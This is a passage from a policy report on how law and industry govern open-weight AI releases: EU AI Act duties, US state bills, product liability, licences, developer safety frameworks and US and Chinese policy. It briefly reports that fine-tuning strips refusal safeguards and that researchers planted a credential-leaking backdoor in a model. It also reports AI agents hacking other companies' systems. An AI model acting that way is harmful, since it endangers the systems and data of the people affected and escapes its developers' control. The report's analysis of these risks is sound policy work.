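A developer may sell optional extras, so DeepSeek's paid service doesn't by itself disqualify the weights it gives away. But a company that tries to control what others do with its model could lose the exemption. The law firm Orrick warns in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that this could happen if contract terms meant to assign responsibility for modifications limit the freedom to modify.

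The exemption ends if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act ties to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if it was trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The exemption makes sense because published weights already give outsiders much of the transparency that the lifted duties are meant to provide. It ends at systemic risk because weights don't show whether anyone has tested the model for severe dangers or reduced them.

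Providers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission, test for and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. They can contest the classification by showing that their model isn't among the most advanced. Many open-weight developers could try this, because their models usually trail the best closed ones by several months. Providers can't contest the classification on the basis of safeguards such as refusal training, which makes sense when users can remove those safeguards.

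The Singaporean company is far above the line, so it has all of these duties whatever its licence says.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Act doesn't specify how much someone must change a model to become the provider of the modified model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

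The Spanish firm would have to train on about 12 trillion tokens to cross that threshold, 60,000 times as many as it used. Even the longest attack in O'Brien and colleagues' filtering experiment reached about one six-hundredth of the threshold.

Gomes calls this a regulatory blind spot, because the most dangerous modifications can use hardly any compute. That is right about the numerical indicator, but the general test might still cover a modifier who used little compute to remove every safeguard from a very capable model, since this could significantly change the model's systemic risk. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats the one-third rule as the deciding condition, so a modifier has little reason to expect the Commission to pursue such a case. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

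The Commission chose a relative threshold to treat modifications of small and large models alike. It acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the threshold and says it may change its approach. It also argues that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how a modification that extensive would change the systemic risk. By the same reasoning, the original developer of a model with systemic risk should consider small, foreseeable modifications in its own assessment. These include the one in the example, where a company accidentally weakens refusals through ordinary fine-tuning.

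If the modifier of a model with systemic risk doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is instead a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP, or about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$. A third of the Singaporean model's real compute is about 22 times higher. When a developer keeps its compute secret, people who modify its model can therefore become subject to provider duties after using less compute, although the Spanish firm would still be far below the threshold.

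A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the changes and the new training data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modifier must also assess and reduce that risk.

Under the rules for general-purpose models, nobody in the example has a clear duty to retest the modified version before it reaches the pharmacies. The pharmacy chain has separate duties for the finished chatbot. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell users that they are talking to a machine, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), but that notice would not have protected the flatmate.

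### What the Code of Practice asks

Providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Its transparency chapter does not cover free, open-source models without systemic risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk. The experts who led its drafting expected it to apply to about 5 to 15 providers, but they warn in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that hundreds of models may soon pass the $10^{25}$ threshold.

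Under the Code's safety chapter, a company that signs must adopt a written safety framework, with criteria for which risks are acceptable. It must confirm the framework at least two weeks before a model reaches the market and complete a full risk assessment before release. If the risks aren't acceptable, it must add protections and reassess the risks. Protections should also withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how the company plans to release the model. This standard is hard to meet with open weights because outside teams have broken every safeguard of this kind they have seriously attacked.

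The law firm Gilbert + Tobin lists staged release, starting with registered users of a hosted service, among the Code's examples of protections. Özcan and colleagues note that, according to the Code, open-weight models are hard to monitor after release. The Code puts more emphasis on safeguards before release, documentation, and warnings to the people who will build on the model.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the Code also requires companies to protect their models from theft, except for any model less capable than one that people can already download. The exception is based on marginal risk, since a thief gains little from stealing a model when a better one is free. But it means that one powerful open-weight release can relax the security duties for every weaker model.

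Mistral and OpenAI, which both publish weights, have signed the Code, while Meta has not, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and explain to the Commission how it does so, and it may receive more requests for information.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, order a company to reduce risks or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This later deadline applies to DeepSeek-R1 but not to gpt-oss, which OpenAI released three days after the cutoff.

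The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests concerned safety, outside testing and monitoring. Mondaq reports that the other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content. Open-source developers must also publish these summaries.

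Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were among those that received the Commission's requests, but the Commission did not name them. Some of them may well publish weights. The two recipients named so far are OpenAI and Anthropic, which received questions about hacking by their AI agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Those incidents involved models that the companies had kept to themselves. The requests aren't findings of wrongdoing, and no fine or recall against an open-weight developer seems to have become public.

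A Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Such an order could stop the developer of the Singaporean model from offering the weights in the EU, but it wouldn't affect existing copies. The open-source exemption may also make smaller foreign developers harder to reach, because they don't need a representative in the EU to answer the Commission's letters.

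### American state laws

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers responsible for other people's modified versions of their models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than $10^{26}$ operations to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent these models from causing or materially enabling critical harms, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack.

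The duty extended to "covered model derivatives", which included copies and most fine-tuned versions. Anyone who modified a model took over as its developer only after using at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. The Spanish firm used about 1/25,000 of that compute, so the Singaporean company would have remained responsible for taking reasonable care over the modified version.

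Supporters of open weights objected that a developer can't supervise strangers. The bill partly allowed for this. It required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, and to take reasonable care, not to guarantee that nothing would go wrong. The best argument for the derivative rule is that the original developer chooses to make a release it can't reverse, and is often the only party able to test for the worst modifications. In his veto message, Newsom criticised the bill for relying on cost and size, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous.

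Later laws mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the state legislature amended to follow SB 53 closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents |
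| Does publishing weights avoid the duties? | No | No, it counts as deployment | No, it counts as deployment |
| Who answers for a lightly modified copy? | The original developer | Nobody specifically | Nobody specifically |
| Are foreign developers exempt? | No | No | No, if the model is deployed or operates in New York |

The two newer laws, in California and New York, cover models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and place their heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. A model trained with a tenth of the compute used for the Singaporean model would exceed the EU's systemic-risk threshold but fall outside all three American measures. Penalties reach $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York. To penalize a foreign company, either state's attorney general would have to establish that the state's courts have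 jurisdiction over it and then collect the penalty.

Publishing weights changes some of what SB 53 requires in practice. A large developer must describe how it secures its "unreleased" weights, but this requirement doesn't cover weights it has published. The law also requires reports of unauthorised modifications that lead to injury. In the example, the modification led to an injury, but the developer's licence had authorised the modification.

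The poisoning is too small for the other main category of incident, which involves catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The flatmate can't sue under the Act, because only the attorney general can enforce its penalties. These answers depend on the definitions in the California and New York laws, so Illinois's SB 315 has to be read separately.

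### Who compensates the injured person

In the EU, the flatmate's best claim against a company may come under the new Product Liability Directive. It treats software as a product and lets people injured by a defective product claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under a 1985 directive that didn't clearly cover software.

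The directive has no compute threshold. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as the manufacturer. Unless other safety rules set a different test, a modification is substantial if it increases the risk in a way that the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee. The Spanish firm could therefore be a manufacturer under the directive even though its modification is too small to make it a provider under the AI Act.

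The firm could reply that the Singaporean company knew fine-tuning might weaken refusals. If the company had included this in its risk assessment, the modification might not count as substantial, and the flatmate would have a stronger claim against the original developer. A careful risk assessment, which the AI Act requires, could therefore make the developer more likely to be held liable, but it could also help the developer show that it had warned people about the risk.

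Gomes's claim that deployers of modified models bear product liability is too broad, because the directive applies to those who make, substantially modify, import or in some cases distribute a product, not to everyone who uses one. The pharmacy chain would probably count as a manufacturer because it assembled the chatbot itself, but a chain that had bought a finished chatbot from another company might not.

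Volunteers have more protection because the directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into its own product is responsible for the whole product. A developer that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid service would find it harder to claim this exclusion. It could still argue that a file of weights is only information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product, but courts have yet to settle this.

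The companies could still be liable even though the customer committed a crime. If a defect and another person's act both contributed to an injury, the manufacturer's liability to the injured person stays the same. But the flatmate would have to show that the chatbot was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. She would also need evidence of the conversation, which the pharmacy chain may have in its logs. If the customer had used a private copy at home, there might be no record.

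Under the directive, individuals can claim compensation for injuries, damaged property and lost personal data, but companies cannot claim for business losses. Banks like those attacked in South Korea in 2026 would have to rely on other law.

In the United States, the flatmate would mostly rely on state law about negligence and defective products. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims proceed against the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, treating the app as a product. The company hosted the service and controlled both the model and the app, so the case doesn't show how a court would divide responsibility for an open-weight model.

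In a negligence case, a court would ask what each company could have foreseen and prevented. The pharmacy chain could have added a filter, and the Spanish firm could have repeated the refusal tests. The original developer could cite a warning about fine-tuning, like the one in OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss. Downstream companies can learn from such a warning what to check, but it also proves that the developer foresaw the danger. The model-sharing site is the least likely of the four to pay, unless it knew about a specific danger and ignored it.

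### Enforcing a licence

A developer can forbid harmful uses in its licence, but the injured flatmate usually can't enforce a licence between two companies. Only the developer can, and it first has to discover the breach, which is unlikely if the model runs on a private computer.

The developer also needs a legal basis for its claim. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an American appeals court held that a copyright owner can enforce the conditions of an open-source software licence through copyright law. But it is uncertain whether copyright covers a model's weights, because American copyright protects only human authorship and an algorithm, not a programmer, sets the weights. If it doesn't, the developer may have to rely on a contract, which generally binds only people who accepted its terms and may not bind someone who received a copy from a friend.

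No court seems to have decided whether a developer can enforce an open-weight licence's ban on harmful uses. Such bans can still influence established companies, which employ lawyers and have reputations to protect, but they are much less useful against a fraudster or a foreign army.

Licences also contain disclaimers meant to protect the developer. Apache 2.0 disclaims warranties and limits the developer's liability as far as the law permits. But under the EU directive, no contract can exclude a manufacturer's liability to an injured person. The disclaimer could still matter if the pharmacy chain tried to recover its losses from the Singaporean company.

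### Microsoft and NVIDIA's advice to deployers

In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance for companies that run open-weight models. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, they warn that these companies may have to supply controls that a hosted model's provider would otherwise handle. The guidance divides the risks into five categories, including cybersecurity and data protection, and 30 narrower types.

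It advises companies to confirm where a model came from before testing how it behaves, and to record the file's integrity as an unresolved risk if nobody has signed it. Help Net Security describes a case in which researchers planted a backdoor in an Alibaba model, causing it to leak a project's credentials when the trigger appeared. Microsoft and NVIDIA also recommend controls that a company can update quickly, such as filters, access limits and human oversight, because replacing the weights may take too long.

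For the pharmacy chain, this would have meant finding out that the Spanish firm had changed the model, retesting its refusals and adding a filter. The filter might have stopped the answer even if nobody had noticed the weakened refusals.

Both companies have a commercial interest in this advice. Microsoft sells cloud services and security software, while NVIDIA sells the processors that run open-weight models and publishes such models itself. If deployers accept responsibility for the missing controls, they may buy more of these products, and developers such as NVIDIA may face less pressure to solve the problem before release. The advice is still technically sound, because the deployer is often the only company involved that can see how people use the model.

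The guidance isn't law and can't transfer the developer's legal duties to its customers. But it could matter in a negligence case, because courts often look at published industry practice when deciding what a careful company would have done. The flatmate's lawyers could use it against the pharmacy chain, and the Singaporean company's lawyers could use it to argue that the chain should pay.

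## Who decides on open-weight releases today

In most of the world, the company that trained a model decides whether to publish its weights. The EU AI Act and some American state laws may require the company to test the model or publish documents about it first. In an extreme case, the European Commission could order a model off the market. But no major government seems to require developers to get permission before each release. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 leaves the choice between an open and a closed release "fundamentally up to the developer".

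### Eleven days in July

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. Within a day, K3 had displaced Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched leaderboard for front-end coding, the first Chinese model to do so, according to The Wire China. The result got Washington's attention, although one coding leaderboard is a narrow measure and K3 did much worse than American models in the joint British and American cyber tests.

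American officials had eleven days to react before the weights became public. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot AI of distillation (training a model on another model's answers) and of illegally acquiring Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions that week. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, called for mandatory safety testing of the most advanced models. China rejected the claim that its developers had used distillation unfairly. On 27 July, the day Moonshot AI published the weights, China threatened to answer any penalties with its own.

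Outsiders can't easily judge the accusations. Kratsios said the government had evidence of distillation, but the House Homeland Security Committee described him in a July statement as saying that Moonshot AI "may have operated" a covert platform for it. It's also unclear how many Blackwell chips the government believes the company has.

Most of the reaction concerned how Moonshot AI had made K3 and whether Chinese companies were catching up. Warner's proposal and a similar one from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dealt with what people might do with such a model. Dozens of other technology companies urged Washington not to restrict open models. Sanctions for distillation would apply equally to a closed model, and they wouldn't remove copies of an open model that people had already downloaded.

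### What developers say would stop them

Several developers have published conditions under which they would hold a model back. The developers themselves set these conditions and judge whether a model meets them.

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, when it was still releasing the weights of its best models. The company must stop developing a model if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the framework's catastrophic scenarios and Meta can't reduce the risk. If the model would provide "significant uplift" towards such a scenario without enabling it, Meta must withhold it until the risk is lower.

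The word "uniquely" makes the stricter condition depend on marginal risk. If a rival's open model already lets a small group carry out one of the scenarios, an equally capable model from Meta would not uniquely enable it, so Meta would not have to stop development on that ground. It therefore becomes harder for a new model to reach the highest category as the models already in circulation become more dangerous, though the new model might still provide enough uplift for Meta to withhold it.

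OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to deploy a model with High capability only if it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm". A hosted model can meet this condition with filters and account checks, but a model with published weights would need safeguards that survive modification, and no such safeguard has a good record against outside attackers. A High rating is therefore close to a ban on publishing weights, so the release of gpt-oss depended heavily on OpenAI's finding that the model was below High.

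OpenAI also allows itself to relax the rule if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that it says so publicly and concludes that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that caution achieves nothing when a rival has already released such a model, but it also means the least careful developer can influence the standards of a more careful one.

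Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a "heightened risk of severe harm". If a model reaches one of these levels, Google must show that its safeguards are adequate before general release. The company publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models and keeps its stronger Gemini models closed, so it has had little reason to block an open release under the framework.

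In May 2024, Mistral, Meta, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, now Z.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. Each company chooses its own thresholds, so outsiders can't check the promise of a company that hasn't published any. Mistral had published no capability threshold when Özcan and colleagues reviewed its policies in July 2025. Two years after the summit, Z.ai had still published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

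| Developer | Condition for holding a model back | Known effect on open-weight releases |
|---|---|---|
| Meta (2025 framework) | "Significant uplift" towards a catastrophic scenario | None |
| OpenAI (2025 framework) | High capability without sufficient safeguards | A delay to gpt-oss for more tests, then release |
| Google | A critical capability level without adequate safeguards | None |
| Mistral | The Seoul promise | None |
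| Z.ai | The Seoul promise | Two weeks of testing before GLM-5.3's weights came out |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI | No known published threshold | None |

No developer seems to have announced that it was keeping a model's weights private because the model crossed one of these thresholds. The nearest case is Meta's decision in 2023 to hold back the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, but Meta did so because it lacked time for red-teaming, and it had no such framework then. The thresholds may have had more influence than the public record shows, since companies have little reason to announce that they dropped a planned release. Developers also choose which models to consider for open release. Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max, its flagship of late 2025, as a hosted service, although it has no known threshold that would have required this.

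Meta's recent decisions show how hard it is to tell whether a company withholds weights for safety or business reasons. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, which The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* describes as the company's first frontier model without open weights. Meta says it tested Spark before and after adding safeguards, under an updated policy called the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which defines threat models, test procedures and thresholds for deployment. The results before safeguards are more useful for deciding whether to publish weights. But the testing doesn't show that Meta kept Spark closed because of a threshold, since a company may also keep its best model closed to sell access to it or to avoid helping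 competitors.

Four months later, Zuckerberg promised to publish the weights of a newer version, Muse Spark 1.2. According to Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model*, he argued that a few companies should not control superintelligence, and that falling behind in AI could become a greater national security problem than individual risks from developing it. Capability tests cannot settle either argument. Meta may not have kept the promise yet. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a November Reuters report in The Straits Times, includes Muse Glimmer but no version of Spark in its examples of American open-weight models.

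### From monitoring to a voluntary testing plan

The US government studied whether to restrict open-weight releases most fully in July 2024. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, had to advise President Joe Biden on models whose weights are widely available. It compared their risks with those of closed models and existing technology, and found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, watch for signs of growing danger and be ready to act.

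A year later, the Trump administration's Action Plan was more favourable to open models. It recommended making computing power easier for start-ups and academics to obtain, and described open models as strategically valuable because they could become global standards. It also asked CAISI, the government's AI evaluation centre, to examine Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions, which probably explains why CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking for both.

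Neither document created a way to examine a model before release. President Trump took a step towards one on 2 June 2026 with an executive order that lets AI companies voluntarily submit their most advanced models for government review. The administration had sped up its safety work after Anthropic warned in April that its model Mythos was good at finding software vulnerabilities. On 4 August, officials described the resulting framework to companies at the White House. The administration had not published the framework and might never do so, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

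Bloomberg and Politico both reported, citing anonymous sources, that the framework exempts open-weight models, but they described the exemption differently. Bloomberg led with Chinese models and presented the decision as sparing America's rivals. In Politico's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) write that the policy wouldn't apply to open models in general and would focus on the best products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The two accounts are compatible, because a general exemption would cover Chinese models too, but Bloomberg's headline could suggest that American open models still have to undergo the tests.

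The White House may have exempted open models for either of two reasons. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that these models don't yet match the best American ones. If that is the reason, the framework should cover them once they become capable enough. But if the White House exempted them because they are open, the exemption could last however capable they become. Outsiders don't have the framework's text, so they can't tell which reason applies, or how the framework would treat a model like Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta launched as a closed product and then promised to publish.

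A good argument for the exemption is that the programme is voluntary and Chinese developers would probably decline. Asking only American open-weight developers to submit their models could slow them down without making Chinese releases any safer. The objection is that early testing matters more for open models than for closed ones, because nobody can fix the downloaded copies later. Under the exemption, the government can test most open models only after they are public, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

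National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross defended the administration's light approach at a cybersecurity conference in Las Vegas, saying regulation would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through the necessary process. This is a fair criticism of rules that list particular tests or scores. It applies less to a general duty to test a model with the best methods available, because that duty wouldn't need rewriting whenever the methods change.

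Bessent has proposed a different system, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms largely regulate themselves. An independent agency would review models for safety, and AI companies would have a significant say in how it reviewed them. Bloomberg could not establish whether this would become part of the June order or remain a separate plan.

### Bills against misuse

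American measures on open-weight models mix two concerns, that people might use a model to cause harm and that American companies might come to depend on Chinese developers. A measure can help with one of these without helping with the other.

| Measure | Status at the start of December 2026 | Main concern | Effect on a developer's right to publish weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House testing framework | Unpublished and voluntary | Misuse | None, because open models are exempt |
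| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft from June | Misuse | Audits and disclosure for the largest developers |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposal from July | Misuse | Could allow the government to stop a model before its weights are public |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Through a House subcommittee on 1 September | Dependence | None |
| Ban on DeepSeek in federal civilian systems | Announced in October | Dependence | None |
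| House report's recommendations | Published on 20 November | Dependence | None |
| Disclosure of Chinese AI use | Under discussion in November | Dependence | None |

The most detailed proposal on misuse came from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, two days after Trump's order. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), their draft Great American AI Act would cover companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained the most powerful models. These companies would have to publish a safety plan and, before releasing a new model, disclose which risks they had assessed, what they found and how they responded. Licensed auditors would check every six months whether the companies were following their plans. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

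Meta would be the most obvious open-weight developer in this group. The disclosure rule would suit open releases fairly well, because it applies while the developer can still change its mind. The audits would be less useful, since an auditor who found a problem three months after publication could improve only the next model. Smaller developers would fall below the revenue limit however capable their models were. For three years, the draft would also stop states from regulating how companies develop AI, which could override parts of the California and New York laws.

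The draft would give CAISI a permanent legal basis and authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. By comparison, Congress gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology $10 million for the 2026 financial year specifically to evaluate the abilities and weaknesses of Chinese models and estimate how far behind they are, according to The Star's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China’s AI capabilities* (2026).

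Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed a more forceful measure in July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems. Their AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to shut down or slow models that the government considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Companies would have to build the technical means to do this. A kill switch can work on a company's own servers, but people who modify downloaded weights could remove one built into the file. The power would therefore be useful for open models only if the government used it before the weights were published.

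### Measures against dependence on Chinese models

The Department of Homeland Security has banned the Chinese developer DeepSeek's technology from federal civilian IT systems. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026) announced the order on 19 October. It names only DeepSeek, although Reuters had reported a month earlier that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

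The two House committees that examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere want a broader ban. Their report of 20 November recommends barring Chinese models from all federal systems and from work on federal contracts, though a contractor could still use Qwen for its other customers. According to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the committees would also remove such models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and forbid buying them with federal cybersecurity grants.

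The committees also want the government to help American developers publish better open models. They propose a national initiative that would provide public computing power, shared testing facilities and dependable federal customers. American developers would also get a lawful way to train their models on the outputs of leading American closed models, a practice called distillation. Uren calls the plan to build a domestic alternative "great" and expects OpenAI and Anthropic to lobby against legal distillation. The Manhattan Institute's practical argument for this kind of initiative is that American companies publish open models voluntarily and irregularly, so a business can't plan around the next one.

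The chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compare Chinese models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen point out that a model can be harder to trace than a radio on a mast, because people rename it and build it into other products. But the comparison is less convincing on control. If Beijing cut off access to future models, Airbnb could keep running its customer service on the version of Qwen it already has, though the loss of improvements and new releases would hurt more each year.

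The chairmen also point to new Chinese licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. They think this is how cheap models start to become expensive. They may be right, but the practice isn't unique to China. Meta's Llama 4 licence has a similar condition for companies whose products and services have more than 700 million monthly users.

Misuse gets less attention in the recommendations than in the argument for them. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer found in September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which had been too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairmen conclude that nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. This overstates the change, because the gap in their own example is five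 months and Epoch AI put GLM-5.3's gap at six to seven. It is more troubling that anyone could download a model with these abilities less than six months after an American company restricted them.

Banning Chinese models from government offices wouldn't stop criminals from using them. The committees' proposals to share information about threats and strengthen defences are better suited to that problem. Their plan for more American open models could make criminal misuse worse if those models were equally capable and no harder to modify. The shared testing facilities might reduce this risk, but only if a poor result could delay a model's release.

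Smalley quotes Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who expects companies and utilities to ignore security whenever a cheaper product is available. The House investigation's findings are more mixed, because DoorDash had put several technical protections around the Chinese models it used. Mint reports that Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", although no law required it to. Cursor's owner, SpaceX, develops the competing Grok models, so the company also has a commercial reason to phase them out.

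The Open-Source AI Leadership Act takes a milder approach. Its sponsor, Rep. Gabe Evans (2026), says the Commerce Department would look for barriers to adopting American open models and work with start-ups to remove them. The department would also publish assessments of models from "foreign adversaries", covering data security, censorship, safeguards against misuse and help with weapons. It would compare these models with American ones on cost and performance.

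China's state-run Global Times accuses the bill's supporters of double standards in *GT Voice: Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*. The criticism is partly valid for misuse, because a model that readily helps a hacker is just as dangerous if it comes from California. It is much weaker for dependence, because that concern is specifically about the developer's country. The newspaper also exaggerates the bill's progress by writing that Congress had advanced it, when only a subcommittee had.

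In November the administration was considering a still narrower rule. Three people told Reuters that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models. The aim was to discourage companies from using the models without imposing restrictions that might anger the industry or Beijing. The sources couldn't say whether the idea was gaining support. Under such a rule, customers would learn where a model came from but not whether anyone had tested it. Companies could comply only if they knew which models were in the products they buy.

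By then, American officials had stopped short of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies over distillation, although Z.ai has been on the Commerce Department's Entity List since January 2025. The listing limits what American companies may export to Z.ai but doesn't stop them from downloading its models. Washington has done more to restrict the chips that Chinese developers need. On 16 November the department issued an interim rule against renting restricted chips through data centres in other countries. If the rule works, Chinese companies may have weaker models to release later, but it can't affect the models they have already released.

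### A new majority in January

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Garbarino and Moolenaar, both Republicans, will therefore lose their chairmanships in January, and their successors will decide whether to take up the recommendations.

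The new majority has promised to investigate AI companies, data centres and chip sales to China. Lau and colleagues don't list open-weight releases separately, but Democrats may address them through broader safety bills. Trahan was rewriting another bill she had co-written with Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act, and might proceed without him. According to Politico, her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal rules and require more reporting of safety incidents. Outside Congress, a business leaders' group called the Leadership Now Project wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Unlike a reporting requirement, that power could keep weights private if the government used it before their release.

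New investigations are more likely than new laws. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so Democrats will usually need Republican support and often Trump's. Chip controls already have some of that support, since the House leaders of both parties want to add new limits to the annual defence bill. It's less clear that enough members of either party want to restrict open weights.

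### China's support for open releases

China's leaders have encouraged open models as national policy. The State Council, the country's cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", as the House report notes. The day after K3's launch, President Xi Jinping urged his audience at the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". He also warned about how fast AI was advancing.

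American legislators see this policy as a plan to make other countries dependent. They cite researchers at a Chinese state academy who wrote of combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Global Times presents the same policy as inclusive and attributes its success to quality and low cost. Both accounts can be partly right, because the government may want other countries to become dependent even though developers outside China choose these models because they are good and cheap.

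China's binding rules on generative AI mainly cover services offered to the public in China. A company offering such a service must follow the country's content rules and often has to complete a security assessment and register the service with the authorities. Uploading weights for foreigners to download isn't such a service, so the rules affect an open release mostly through the developer's own chatbot and the Chinese products that others build on the model. The second version of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, warns that flaws in an open model can spread to everything built on it, and that criminals may find it easier to train harmful versions. But the framework is guidance, and it sets no capability level above which a developer must keep the weights private.

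Some signs suggest this could change. The House chairmen write that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, and The Wire China argues that limits may now be necessary. The chairmen are repeating a second-hand claim and want Americans to worry about dependence, while the magazine is offering its own judgement. Beijing might impose limits to keep valuable technology from competitors or to prevent misuse. A ban on foreign downloads would serve the first purpose but do little for the second, because people inside China could still misuse or leak the weights. No order against a particular release has become public, and Moonshot AI published K3 ten days after Xi's speech.

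### The British position

No UK law specifically controls the publication of weights. The government promised in 2024 to put binding requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but no such law is in force. The UK AI Security Institute can advise a developer not to publish, but it relies on companies' cooperation for early access and can't forbid a release.

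## Proposals for governing releases and the arguments over them

Most developers can publish a capable model's weights without showing anyone outside the company that the model is safe. Some companies and researchers want governments to require a safety test first. Others fear that new rules would end open releases.

### The July letter

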